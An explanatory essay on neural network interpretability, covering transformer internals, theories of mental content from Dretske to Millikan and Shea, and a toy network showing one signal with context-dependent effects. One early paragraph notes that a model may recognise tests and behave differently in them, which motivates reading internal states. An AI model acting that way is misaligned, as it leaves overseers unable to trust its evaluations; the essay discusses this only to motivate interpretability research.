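# What a neural network's internal states represent, and how far an outside observer can read them

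## What does it mean to read an internal state from outside?

A neural network is a computer program that turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step using arithmetic, and converts the final ones into an output. The lists in between are the network's internal states, which engineers call activations. No programmer decides what any of them represents. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies the lists by, until the outputs are good, and those weights then determine which states each input produces. Reading an internal state from outside means working out from its numbers what the network has detected, what goal it is working toward, or what it is about to do.

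Whoever runs a neural network can see the numbers that make up its internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, contrasts the brain with artificial networks, whose states an experimenter can readily look at, and can also change before letting the computation continue. The difficulty is interpretation, because a state is a list of several thousand numbers with no labels to show what they represent.

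People try to read a network's internal states because its outputs are weak evidence about what produced them. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers while one relies on a rule that carries over to new cases and the other on a shortcut that will fail. A model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. So someone who wants to check whether a chatbot is being honest, or to find out what an autonomous system is aiming at before it acts, would like evidence beyond its answers. Others want to judge whether such a system has anything like feelings. Outputs are even weaker evidence for this, because a model that learned from human writing will talk fluently about pain and joy whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the words.

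### Layers, heads and the running sum

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called layers. In the standard design, each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which reworks each token's list separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns a token's list into a score for every token that could follow it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that DeepSeek-AI presented in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers, 128 attention heads in each layer, and lists of 7,168 numbers.

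Layers do not hand over a fresh list each time. Each one computes an adjustment and adds it to the list already there, so the list at any depth is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Suppose the lists had only three numbers. A token starts as (1, 0, 2). In the first layer the attention heads add (0, −1, 1), which gives (1, −1, 3), and the MLP adds (1, 0, 0), which gives (2, −1, 3). Write h₀ for the starting list, and aₖ and mₖ for what the heads and the MLP of layer k add. Then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the state after layer L is

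h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream's current list of numbers by a table of weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds the result of its computation back in. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Any later part of the network that takes a state as input counts as a reader of that state.

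An attention head computes three shorter lists from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query against the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average once more, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "Maria dropped the vase because she", a head that gives most of its weight to "Maria" when processing "she" would copy something from the position of "Maria" into the state for "she". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separate from what it copies, so an observer who knows only where it attends does not yet know what it copied.

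The MLP is simpler. It expands each token's list, applies a nonlinear function to every number in it, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the expanded list are the neurons, and there are typically four for every number in the stream.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, as some heads and neurons seem to do by writing the negative of what they read from it. The stream is therefore crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, there are a hundred neurons in earlier layers and a hundred in later layers for every number in the stream, and all of them communicate through it.

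Some models of 2026, including the DeepSeek model and the one in *Motif 3* (2026), carry several parallel streams instead of a single plain sum. The Motif 3 model has four. Each layer takes a weighted blend of the streams as its input, spreads its output across them, and remixes the streams with weights that depend on the input. The remixing weights form a table with no negative entries, in which every row and column sums to one. This stops old contributions from growing uncontrollably over many layers. An observer of such a model has to specify which stream, or which blend, they are reading.

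### Directions

Individual numbers in the stream mean little on their own. Someone could rotate the whole space of lists, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves the same but has quite different numbers. So observers mostly measure or shift states along directions, which are fixed patterns across the numbers.

For the state (2, −1, 3) and the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8) from above, we measure the state along the pattern's direction by multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. This gives the state's projection: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The state (4, 5, −3) contains bigger numbers, but its projection is 0 because the first and third products cancel and the second is 0. Adding the pattern twice to (2, −1, 3) shifts that state by two units to (3.2, −1, 4.6), which has a projection of 5.6.

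This practice assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept, such as French or refusal, has its own direction, and that the projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also list counterexamples, including concepts that a network spreads over several interacting parts of the space.

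### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical thing that does the representing, and the content is what it stands for. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be one neuron or a direction in the residual stream, and the content might be a dog's head or the language of the user's question.

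Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that the field uses the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in its input. An online essay on the same confusion, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from a single influential paper on image classifiers, where "features" include parts of the network, such as edge detectors in the early layers, and parts of the photograph, such as a cat's whiskers.

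Confusing a measurement with a claim about content does the most damage with the states that people care about most. "The model has a deception feature" may mean that activation along some direction is high on a certain set of texts, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on them. It may also mean that the model represents itself as deceiving somebody, which is a claim about content that the measurements don't settle.

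### Information, use and name

Once an observer has chosen a vehicle, the question "what does it represent?" still combines three questions about what information the state carries, what the network does with it, and what the observer should call it. The word "representation" makes these easier to confuse. According to The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, a joint essay by neuroscientists, philosophers and others, some researchers use the word whenever a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus, while others reserve it for an inner model of the world that works even when the thing it models is absent.

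Carrying information is a matter of statistics. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If half of the messages a model receives are in French, the uncertainty about whether the next one will be in French is one bit. A state carries the whole bit if it always differs between French and other messages, and none of it if it does not vary with language.

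Information in this sense is common. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink the printing factory had. Information can also be in a form that is hard to use. The signals that leave the retina contain enough to identify the object in view, but Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that making the object's identity explicit takes a good deal of further processing.

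Knowing what information a state holds does not show what the network does with it, which is a matter of cause and effect. A state may hold exactly what a task requires, in a convenient format, and play no part in the behaviour. Baker and colleagues add that later parts of the network may use the state in a way that does not fit the role a researcher had in mind for it. With the map of Toronto, for example, a walker who lines up the compass rose with a real compass gets where she is going, while one who lines it up backwards reliably gets lost. The map is the same in both cases, but the walkers use it differently.

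The name is the observer's own contribution. It picks one thing out of the many that go along with a state. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could equally stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. For Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cases of this kind show that correlation alone cannot fix what a state is about, and they look to the later parts that use it. (How much of the answer lies there, and how much in the state's causes, is an old dispute.)

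Suppose that a chatbot's internal state measures high along some direction whenever the user has said something false. The state then carries information about falsehood. Later layers may use this information to correct the user or to soften the tone of the reply, or they may not use it at all. An observer could label the direction "knows the claim is false", "about to disagree" or "unusual sentence". All three labels fit the cases observed so far, but they lead to different predictions about the next one.

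### One bell, two rooms

Labels are hardest to get right when a signal is used inconsistently, that is, when it has different effects on different readers or in different contexts. For example, a bell that rings throughout a college at nine o'clock might mean "start" to candidates in the examination hall, who pick up their pens, and "stop" to the early class in the workshop, who switch off their machines. An electrician who traces the wiring can be certain what makes the bell ring and still give it the wrong label for half of the building. The label "nine o'clock" would be correct everywhere, but it describes only the cause and doesn't help anyone predict what people will do when they hear the bell.

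The chatbot's falsehood signal could work like that. After a factual question, a high value might lead to a correction, while in a short story it might help keep a lying character's lies consistent. Some variation is normal, since no two readers use a state in exactly the same way. It becomes a problem when a label that correctly predicts the state's effect on one reader gives a wrong prediction for another.

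Interpretability researchers have long dealt with an ambiguity that is easy to confuse with this one. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input, like a bell that rings at nine, when there is smoke in the kitchen, and when a visitor presses the button at the gate. Here the ambiguity is in the cause, because nobody can tell from the sound what set the bell off, even if people in every room react to it identically.

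Single neurons in language models are often polysemantic. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more concepts than it has numbers to encode them in, so that several have to share each neuron, though Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose without any such shortage. (Their own definition also has a condition about effects: changing the neuron must alter behaviour associated with each of the concepts.)

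A signal can have both problems at once, but they need different fixes. If a neuron is polysemantic, an observer can look for a better vehicle, such as a direction that responds to only one of the unrelated inputs. That doesn't help with the nine o'clock bell, which already responds to exactly one thing. The observer has to go into the rooms and see what happens when it rings.

### Ways of reading

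Observers have four main ways to work out what an internal state represents. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the internal states. If a probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from those states, whether or not the network uses it.

An intervention changes a state partway through the computation so the experimenter can see what changes later. It may be an ablation, which removes a state or component or replaces it with a neutral value, or steering, which adds a chosen direction to a state to change the output.

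If the system produces language, an observer can also ask it about its internal states. A statement the system makes about its own internal states is a self-report, and it counts as introspection only if it is accurate because the state it describes caused it. The remaining method is to reason from one's own case, by assuming that the other system's states mean what similar states mean in oneself. Many people think they do this when they judge that someone else is in pain.

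## Is the meaning of a state fixed by its causes or by its uses?

Every method of reading a network's states ends with an observer labeling a state, and something has to make that label right or wrong. Philosophers were debating what determines a state's meaning long before language models existed, mostly with animals and brains in mind. Some say it is what causes the state, and others say it is how the rest of the system uses it. Most accounts that still have defenders combine the two, so the dispute is largely about how much each contributes.

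### Doorbells and bacteria

On the simplest account, a state means whatever it reliably occurs with, as smoke means fire. Philosophers call this relation covariation. Fred Dretske did much to build a theory of meaning on it, but by *Misrepresentation* (1986) he had concluded that covariation alone was not enough. If a short circuit sets off a doorbell, the ring isn't a sign of a visitor in the way that smoke is a sign of fire, because there is no visitor. People in the house still take it to mean that someone has pressed the button because, as Feser (2010) explains in a summary of Dretske's view, the bell's function is to alert them to this. Dretske calls this functional meaning. It allows for error, since a device can fail to perform its function.

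The doorbell has its function because people gave it one. To find functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, Dretske turned to biological needs, such as those of some marine bacteria for which oxygen is poisonous. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. An experimenter with a bar magnet can make it swim up into the oxygen, which kills it. It seems natural to conclude that the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, and that in this case they indicated it wrongly.

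But Dretske saw a problem with his own example. The magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. To rule out such readings, he appealed to learning. If an animal can recognise a predator by sight or smell and keeps learning new cues, its internal state isn't tied to any fixed list of cues. Only the predator stays the same, so it is the best candidate for what the state means. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, objects that the appeal to learning still doesn't establish that the state can be wrong. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, examines the version in Dretske's later book *Explaining Behavior* and concludes that its attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points toward a better theory.

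### The frog that swallows pellets

The standard test case is a frog. Part of its midbrain, the optic tectum, responds to moving dark spots, and this activity drives the strike at prey. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs reportedly struck at cardboard cutouts with the rough shape and motion of a worm just as they did at real worms. As Allen points out in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, biologists know a lot about how to make a frog stick out its tongue. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog is making a mistake when they do, for example when someone flicks a lead pellet past it and the frog snaps it up and swallows it.

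If the signal in the tectum means whatever it covaries with, the frog made no mistake. The signal occurs for both flies and pellets, so it correlates best with "small dark moving thing", and the pellet was one. If a passing shadow also triggers the signal, the meaning grows to "fly or pellet or shadow", and so on for every other cause, so no occurrence of the signal can ever be false. Landau and Keren call this the disjunction problem, a name they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

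Information theory does not help answer this question. Baker and colleagues consider a person in prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes, so that she reaches to the left for a cup on the right. Suppose that without the glasses her visual system is in state A when the cup is on the left and in state B when it is on the right, with each position equally likely. The state then carries one bit of information about the cup's position. With the glasses on, A and B change places, and the state still carries one bit, even though she now keeps missing the cup.

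A defender of covariation might say that the signal means whatever causes it in normal conditions. According to DeLancey's notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Ruth Millikan replies that statistically normal conditions are too varied to settle what it means. A red face normally goes with sunburn, but also with exertion, overheating and embarrassment. In a laboratory where people flick pellets all day, pellets are the normal cause of a frog's signal, but it would be odd if the people's habits had changed what the signal means.

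### Use by a consumer

Millikan's own proposal, in *Biosemantics* (1989), starts from how a sign is used. A producer makes the sign and a consumer (what the previous section called a reader) acts on it. The sign's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to work in the way that led natural selection to preserve that response. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this to monkeys' alarm calls. A call's content is the circumstance in which the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it would help them survive, whatever caused the call.

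The tongue and the gut are among the systems that use the frog's signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so on Millikan's account the signal means something like "food there", and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The signal can have this meaning even if food is not its most common cause.

Lecture notes from the University of Houston raise the same question about an animal's danger signal, which usually occurs when there is no danger. Covariation would make the signal mean "rustle in the grass", but its consumer is the wiring that makes the animal flee, and the purpose of that wiring is escape from danger. Such a signal can survive despite frequent false alarms. If a needless dash uses one unit of food and missing a predator does as much harm as losing 200, the animal benefits from running whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 200, so a signal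 that is false 99 times out of 100 is still useful.

Karen Neander appeals to biological function but looks first to the system that produces a signal rather than the one that uses it. She argued that a frog's visual system does everything it evolved to do when it responds to a pellet, so the signal means "small dark moving thing" and is true. On her view, a signal can be wrong only if something goes wrong in producing it.

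### Coordination, inference and maps

Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed how a signal that starts with no meaning could acquire one. In his simplest game, the world is in one of two states. A sender sees the state and shows a red or a green light. A receiver sees only the light and picks one of two acts, and both players get a reward if the act suits the state. They can learn by making their choices with balls drawn from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with a ball for each light, and the receiver has an urn for each light, with a ball for each act. Whenever they succeed, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the urn it came from. Chance imbalances grow until red goes with one state and green with the other, and either pairing is equally likely.

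Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state:

log₂( P(state | signal) / P(state) )

Suppose that a fly is in front of the frog 10% of the time, some other small dark moving thing 5% of the time, and neither 85% of the time, and that the signal occurs in the first two cases and never in the third. When the signal occurs, the probabilities become 67%, 33% and zero. The value is log₂(0.67/0.10) for flies and log₂(0.33/0.05) for the other things, about 2.7 bits in both cases. The signal excludes only "neither", so it is never false. The game explains how a signal comes to have a use, but this measure of its content leaves out what the frog gains by catching each thing, which is the only difference between a fly and a pellet, so the disjunction problem returns.

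A frog does little with its signal apart from snapping, but human thoughts also combine with each other. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) makes this central. An inner symbol's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning and decision, between the senses and behaviour. For example, an inner arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" means "if … then" partly because the system tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when "Felix is a cat" is also present. It also tends to produce "Felix is not a cat" when "Felix is not an animal" is present. Only some causes and effects count towards conceptual role, just as the culinary role of herring includes their effects on human dinners but not their effects on penguins.

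Block admits that he has no finished rule for which inferences determine a concept. It is unclear, for example, whether two people have the same concept of a tiger if only one of them infers "dangerous" from "tiger". He suggests replacing the choice between same and different meaning with degrees of similarity. The frog's signal runs from the retina to the tongue and takes part in no reasoning, so its role is too limited for anyone to work out whether the signal is about flies.

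Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) draws on both causes and uses. In his theory, a state can be connected to the world by correlation or by structural correspondence, where relations among inner states match relations among things outside. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each active at a particular place in a maze, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the links among the cells match the layout of the maze. With enough parts on each side, some match can always be found. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if later processing uses it, as when the rat activates chains of these cells to choose a route. That use must also help explain how the system succeeds at a task that evolution, learning or design has stabilised.

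On Shea's account, a correlation is enough to give the frog's signal its content. The signal's correlation with food explains successful feeding directly, while its correlation with small dark things explains it only because most such things around a frog are edible. Shea's account therefore seems to give the signal a content close to the one Millikan's gives it.

### The argument for use

The reasoning behind the consumer accounts can be set out in steps:

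1. A state that represents something can also misrepresent it, by occurring when the thing is absent.
2. If a state meant whatever it covaries with, anything that regularly triggered it would be part of its meaning, and its occurrence could never be a mistake.
3. So covariation alone does not give a state its meaning. Something else has to mark some of its causes as the right ones.
4. What marks them is whether the system's response to the state succeeds when that cause is present.
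5. So the meaning of a state depends at least partly on how the system uses it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, because there are other ways to pick out the right causes. Neander offers one and Fodor another, which Slater also disputes. Fodor proposed that wrong causes depend on right ones. On his account, pellets trigger a fly signal only because flies do, but flies would trigger it even if pellets didn't. This is hard to apply to the frog, which would keep snapping at small dark things even if none of them were flies. Neander's proposal fits the frog but can't count its response to a pellet as an error. Anyone who finds that acceptable has a reason to stop at step 3.

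Judging states by their success may also count too many of them as correct. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) treats it as a serious possibility that objects have no colours. If they have none, experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way, however useful they are for picking fruit. She argues that Millikan's theory has trouble allowing for this, as do Dretske's and Fodor's. Millikan can accept a danger signal that is nearly always false, but it must have been true on some past occasions, or fleeing would not have helped survival.

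A state's content may also depend on its history. Landau and Keren recall Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning accidentally produces from a swamp. Swampman has all the right machinery but no evolutionary past, so if past success gives states their content, its states have none. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but allows content to build up as Swampman learns from what works. By the same reasoning, the states of neural networks can have content, because training has shaped the networks even though they did not evolve.

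### Too many consumers, and the wrong water

Two further objections concern whether use, even if it matters, is enough to fix a state's meaning. Suppose the frog's signal reaches both the tongue and a circuit that keeps the frog in a good feeding spot. A tongue strike succeeds only if food is there now, but staying is useful as long as insects often pass. The signal then has two contents, "food there now" and "good place to feed".

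The easiest reply is to accept both. Baker and colleagues see nothing wrong with several answers to what a state is for, and note that brains regularly put old states to new work. The brain area that recognises written words may have evolved for faces and objects. (Some philosophers go further and doubt that there is a unique content to find.)

Rosa Cao, a co-author of that paper, gave a stricter reply in *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012). She set two requirements for counting as a receiver. A receiver must be able to obtain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals it gets, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. A single neuron meets neither requirement well. Its firing may correlate with many things outside the body, but it has little or no access to what those signals mean about the world. The animal does have that access,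 and any group of neurons contributes only a little to what the animal does with the signals.

On Cao's view, then, the consumer is the frog, and neither its tongue nor the other circuit is a separate consumer with its own content about insects. This removes the surplus of meanings but makes it harder to assign a meaning to any one state. The difficulty would be serious for a transformer, because an attention head gains nothing from acting on the residual stream and applies the same weights every time once training is over. By Cao's standard, an observer who traces a state to the head that reads it has found an effect of the state, but still has to show what the whole model achieves by it.

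The other objection is that use inside the head may leave open which thing in the world a state is about. In Block's example, taken from Hilary Putnam, a distant planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and pools is a different substance, XYZ. A man on Earth and his duplicate on the other planet both notice that their trousers are on fire, think that water puts out fires, and jump into a pool. The same inner role explains both jumps, but only the man on Earth is thinking about H₂O.

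In Block's two-factor theory, conceptual role is the part of meaning inside the head, and something else, such as a causal link to the substance, determines what the thought is about. This second factor also answers critics who say that inner processing can't produce meaning by itself. Dretske had compared relying on processing alone to cranking an ice cream maker with no cream in it. Block replies that his theory includes the missing ingredient as well as the processing.

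Gilbert Harman wanted a theory of meaning with only one factor, conceptual role, which he extended to include the objects that people see and handle. Block tests this with an astronaut from Earth who lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". The role of the astronaut's word "water" now includes XYZ, which would make the message true, but it ought to be false. Harman has to say that the word's role depends on the substance the astronaut normally uses it for. He might also have to extend the role through other speakers and into the past, so that people who overhear a conversation about Aristotle can refer to him. Block argues that, with these additions, conceptual role contains a theory of reference under another name.

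This objection is weaker against Millikan and Shea, because on their accounts the success of a response already depends on the world. The liquid that put out fires in a creature's past was one substance or the other. So the objection counts against use only when "use" covers just what happens inside the creature. The causes that the objection brings back are the ones that made the response succeed.

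### Belief or desire

Even a state with a settled content can play more than one role. David Chalmers draws attention to this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposes that researchers try to log what an AI system believes and wants over time. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition, such as "the door is closed", with an attitude towards it.

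A household robot might have an internal state with exactly that content. If the state functions as a belief, the robot plans a route that avoids the doorway. If it functions as a desire, the robot goes and shuts the door. The two also fail differently. An open door makes the belief false, but the desire is only unsatisfied, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also draws. Someone who decodes "the door is closed" from the robot's state has found the content and doesn't yet know which attitude it belongs to. For that they need the state's role. (The frog's signal may be too simple for the distinction. Millikan thought that signals of this sort both describe a situation and direct a response, and called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations.)

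### Three conditions for a network

Research on networks sometimes still relies on covariation alone. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers compare two models by measuring how similar each model's states are for every pair of inputs, then checking whether the two sets of similarities agree. Larger and better models agree more, even across different kinds of data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this is because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren object that such agreement shows that the states are organised similarly but not what they represent. For example, the signals of two healthy frogs would agree almost perfectly, but this would not show whether the signals mean food. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that many of the reported matches disappeared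 after a correction for the larger number of accidental correlations in larger models, though some local agreement remained.

A more demanding standard comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She divides a network in two at some layer, so that an upstream part produces a state and a downstream part turns it into an output. The states represent a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if they meet three conditions:

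- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for a state to get the property wrong.

Harding uses a probe to test whether a state carries information about a property. On the standard measure, the probe's average error is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains about the property once the state is known. A low error therefore guarantees that the state carries a good deal of information about the property.

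To test for use, an experimenter erases the information about the property, leaves everything else in the state alone, and sees whether the output gets worse. But a state contains that information only relative to a way of decoding it. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. Since nobody knows exactly how the downstream part of the network decodes a state, Harding substitutes all the successful probes that resemble something that part could plausibly compute. The ablation must increase the uncertainty of every such probe's output. If a probe gives 90% to "noun" and 10% to "verb", its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and an ablation that moved it to 50% each would raise this to one bit. The outputs of probes for other properties should not change.

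That last requirement guards against false positives. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An experimenter erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This doesn't prove that BERT was using that information, because the same edit may also have scrambled information about the sentence's structure that BERT needed.

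To test for misrepresentation, Harding reverses the intervention. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher shifts the state until the stand-in probes move toward "noun", again leaving the rest alone. If BERT's output improves, the original state misrepresented the word. In a later version of the paper, Harding adds that an incorrect representation usually makes performance worse. She also allows that the fault may lie in the upstream part or in a change in the kind of input. Philosophers on Neander's side, she notes, will usually not count a fault caused by a change in input as misrepresentation.

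The three conditions distinguish a representation from a trace better than a probe alone can, but they don't solve the disjunction problem. The frog's single on-off signal carries information about both food and small dark moving things, and no experimenter can erase one and leave the other. The strict test for use therefore can't be run on either description. If the experimenter relaxes the test, as Harding expects people to do in practice, both descriptions pass. The observer also chooses the task used to judge performance, and a language model has gone through several stages of training with different objectives. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

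### World models

Saying that a network has a "world model" is a bigger claim. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to give that claim a testable meaning. The claim is about what is inside the network, so good performance isn't enough to establish it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up positions in a long table can play perfectly without containing a model of the game.

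Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the real living room, and α the camera that turns it into an input. The network's early layers, f₁, turn that input into an internal state. Let φ be the function that takes the real room to the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of the room, in this sense, if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

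g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Reading the plan from the network then gives the same answer as reading it from the room. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise an observer could choose a complicated enough g, define φ to match, and find a "model" of anything.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have recovered it from the raw input. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough linear patterns for gender and for countries and their capitals. Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the linear maps of the world researchers have found in language models are learned. A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output. A network trained to rate the mood of a text will contain information about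 mood, but that information can be recovered from its output, so it isn't emergent.

The definition so far resembles structural correspondence without Shea's requirement that it be used, so Li and colleagues also require the model to be *causal*. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's mood closely enough to be among the best sentiment detectors of the time. When the researchers held it at zero during generation, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron helps determine the mood of what follows without fixing the next character, and this partial effect is enough to meet the condition.

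Li and colleagues' definition has no condition that corresponds to Harding's third. If the frog's signal is the internal state and φ is "small dark moving thing", the equation holds exactly. If φ is "food", it fails for every pellet. Because the definition accepts approximate equality, "food" may also pass while pellets are rare, but the definition doesn't distinguish a mistake by the frog from a poor choice of φ by the observer. To tell them apart, an observer needs an account of what the state is for.

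Li and colleagues' last definition covers *local* world models, which hold only for some states of the world or some kinds of input. Their example is a language model that was trained further on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. It then contained a decodable record of how each action had changed things, but there was no evidence that this record explained any of its behaviour on other text. They speculate that, for general-purpose systems, a world model that works in some contexts is the most anyone can hope to find.

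## How can one signal do different jobs in the same network?

Even a very small network can use a signal inconsistently, as with the college bell. The network below has two signals and two readers, so anyone can check every value by hand.

### Two signals and two readers

Suppose a network answers questions about a statement. Signal s is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Signal c is +1 if the question is "Is this true?" and −1 if it is "Is this false?" The two signals are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

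Reader A keeps a record of whether the statement was true, so it outputs s. Reader B produces the answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. A true statement calls for "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, and in all four cases the correct answer equals s × c. Reader B can compute this product with relu, a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

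y = relu(s + c) + relu(−s − c) − 1

When s and c agree, one relu term is 2 and the other is 0, so y is 1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and y is −1.

| s | c | Reader A's output | Reader B's output, y | y if an experimenter sets s to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe can decode the signal s perfectly by checking whether its value is above zero.

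An experimenter raises s from −1 to +1. Reader A's output always rises by 2. Reader B's output rises by 2 when c is +1 and falls by 2 when c is −1. The two contexts are equally common, so the average effect on reader B is zero, and anyone who looks only at the average will conclude that reader B ignores s. Statistics on the undisturbed network also suggest this, because y is +1 half of the time whatever the value of s. So s alone carries no information about y, but s and c together determine it completely.

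Ablation gives the opposite impression. Setting s to 0 makes y equal 0 in both contexts, which is neither a yes nor a no. Reader B therefore needs s to answer, but the ablation doesn't show which way s pushes the answer. Sorting the cases by c resolves the apparent contradiction between the two experiments.

The signal's effect on reader B would depend on context even if −1 stood for "true" instead of +1. Replacing s with −s and reversing the sign of every weight that multiplies it leaves every output the same, as with the rotated states described earlier. The change only swaps the context in which raising the number raises y with the one in which it lowers y.

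A signal can have different effects in different contexts and still have the same content. In both contexts, reader B answers correctly only if the statement is true when s is +1 and false when s is −1. Millikan's standard is the success of the consumer's response, so by that standard "the statement is true" is a good label in both contexts. A label that describes an effect, such as "about to say yes", fails. An observer who sees this signal only in questions of the form "Is this true?" can't tell which label is right.

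### The local effect of a direction

In a real model, experimenters usually shift a state along a direction. Call the state h, the direction v, and the output of interest f(h). This could be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The gradient of f at h, written ∇f(h), is a list of how fast f rises as each number in h rises. For a small shift of size ε,

f(h + εv) ≈ f(h) + ε (v · ∇f(h))

The local effect of direction v is v · ∇f(h), calculated like a projection. The direction is the same for every input, but its local effect can change because the gradient depends on the state, which depends on the input. If the gradient is (0.5, −2) at one state and (0.5, 1) at another, the direction (1, 1) has a local effect of −1.5 at the first and +1.5 at the second.

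For reader B, the state is the pair (s, c) and the direction that changes only s is (1, 0). The local effect of that direction on y equals c everywhere between s = −1 and s = +1.

If everything after the state were linear, f(h) would have the form w · h + b. The gradient would then be w at every state, and adding a direction would have the same effect on every input. A direction can therefore have different effects in different contexts only if some later step is nonlinear. Transformers have many such steps. A relu neuron passes a change on only if its input is above zero, and an attention head multiplies values by weights that depend on the states it reads. The final multiplication that turns a state into scores is linear, however, so (apart from the rescaling before it) a direction added at the end favours the same tokens every time.

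The formula holds only for small shifts. When c is +1, lowering s from +1 to −1 takes y from +1 to −1, but lowering s further, to −3, takes y back up to +1. A large shift can therefore produce the opposite output from a smaller one, even with the context fixed.

### Making the pair the symbol

Reader B's behaviour looks consistent again if the observer treats the pair (s, c), rather than s alone, as the symbol. There are four pairs, and each always has the same effect on a given reader. For example, "true statement, asked whether it is false" always makes reader B answer no. An observer interested only in reader B could use just two symbols, "s and c agree" and "s and c differ".

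This kind of repair is always possible in a trivial sense. A network with fixed weights always does the same thing with the same complete state, so an observer who treats each complete state as one symbol will never find an inconsistency. But the same complete state rarely recurs on a new input, so labeling it rarely helps the observer predict what the network will do.

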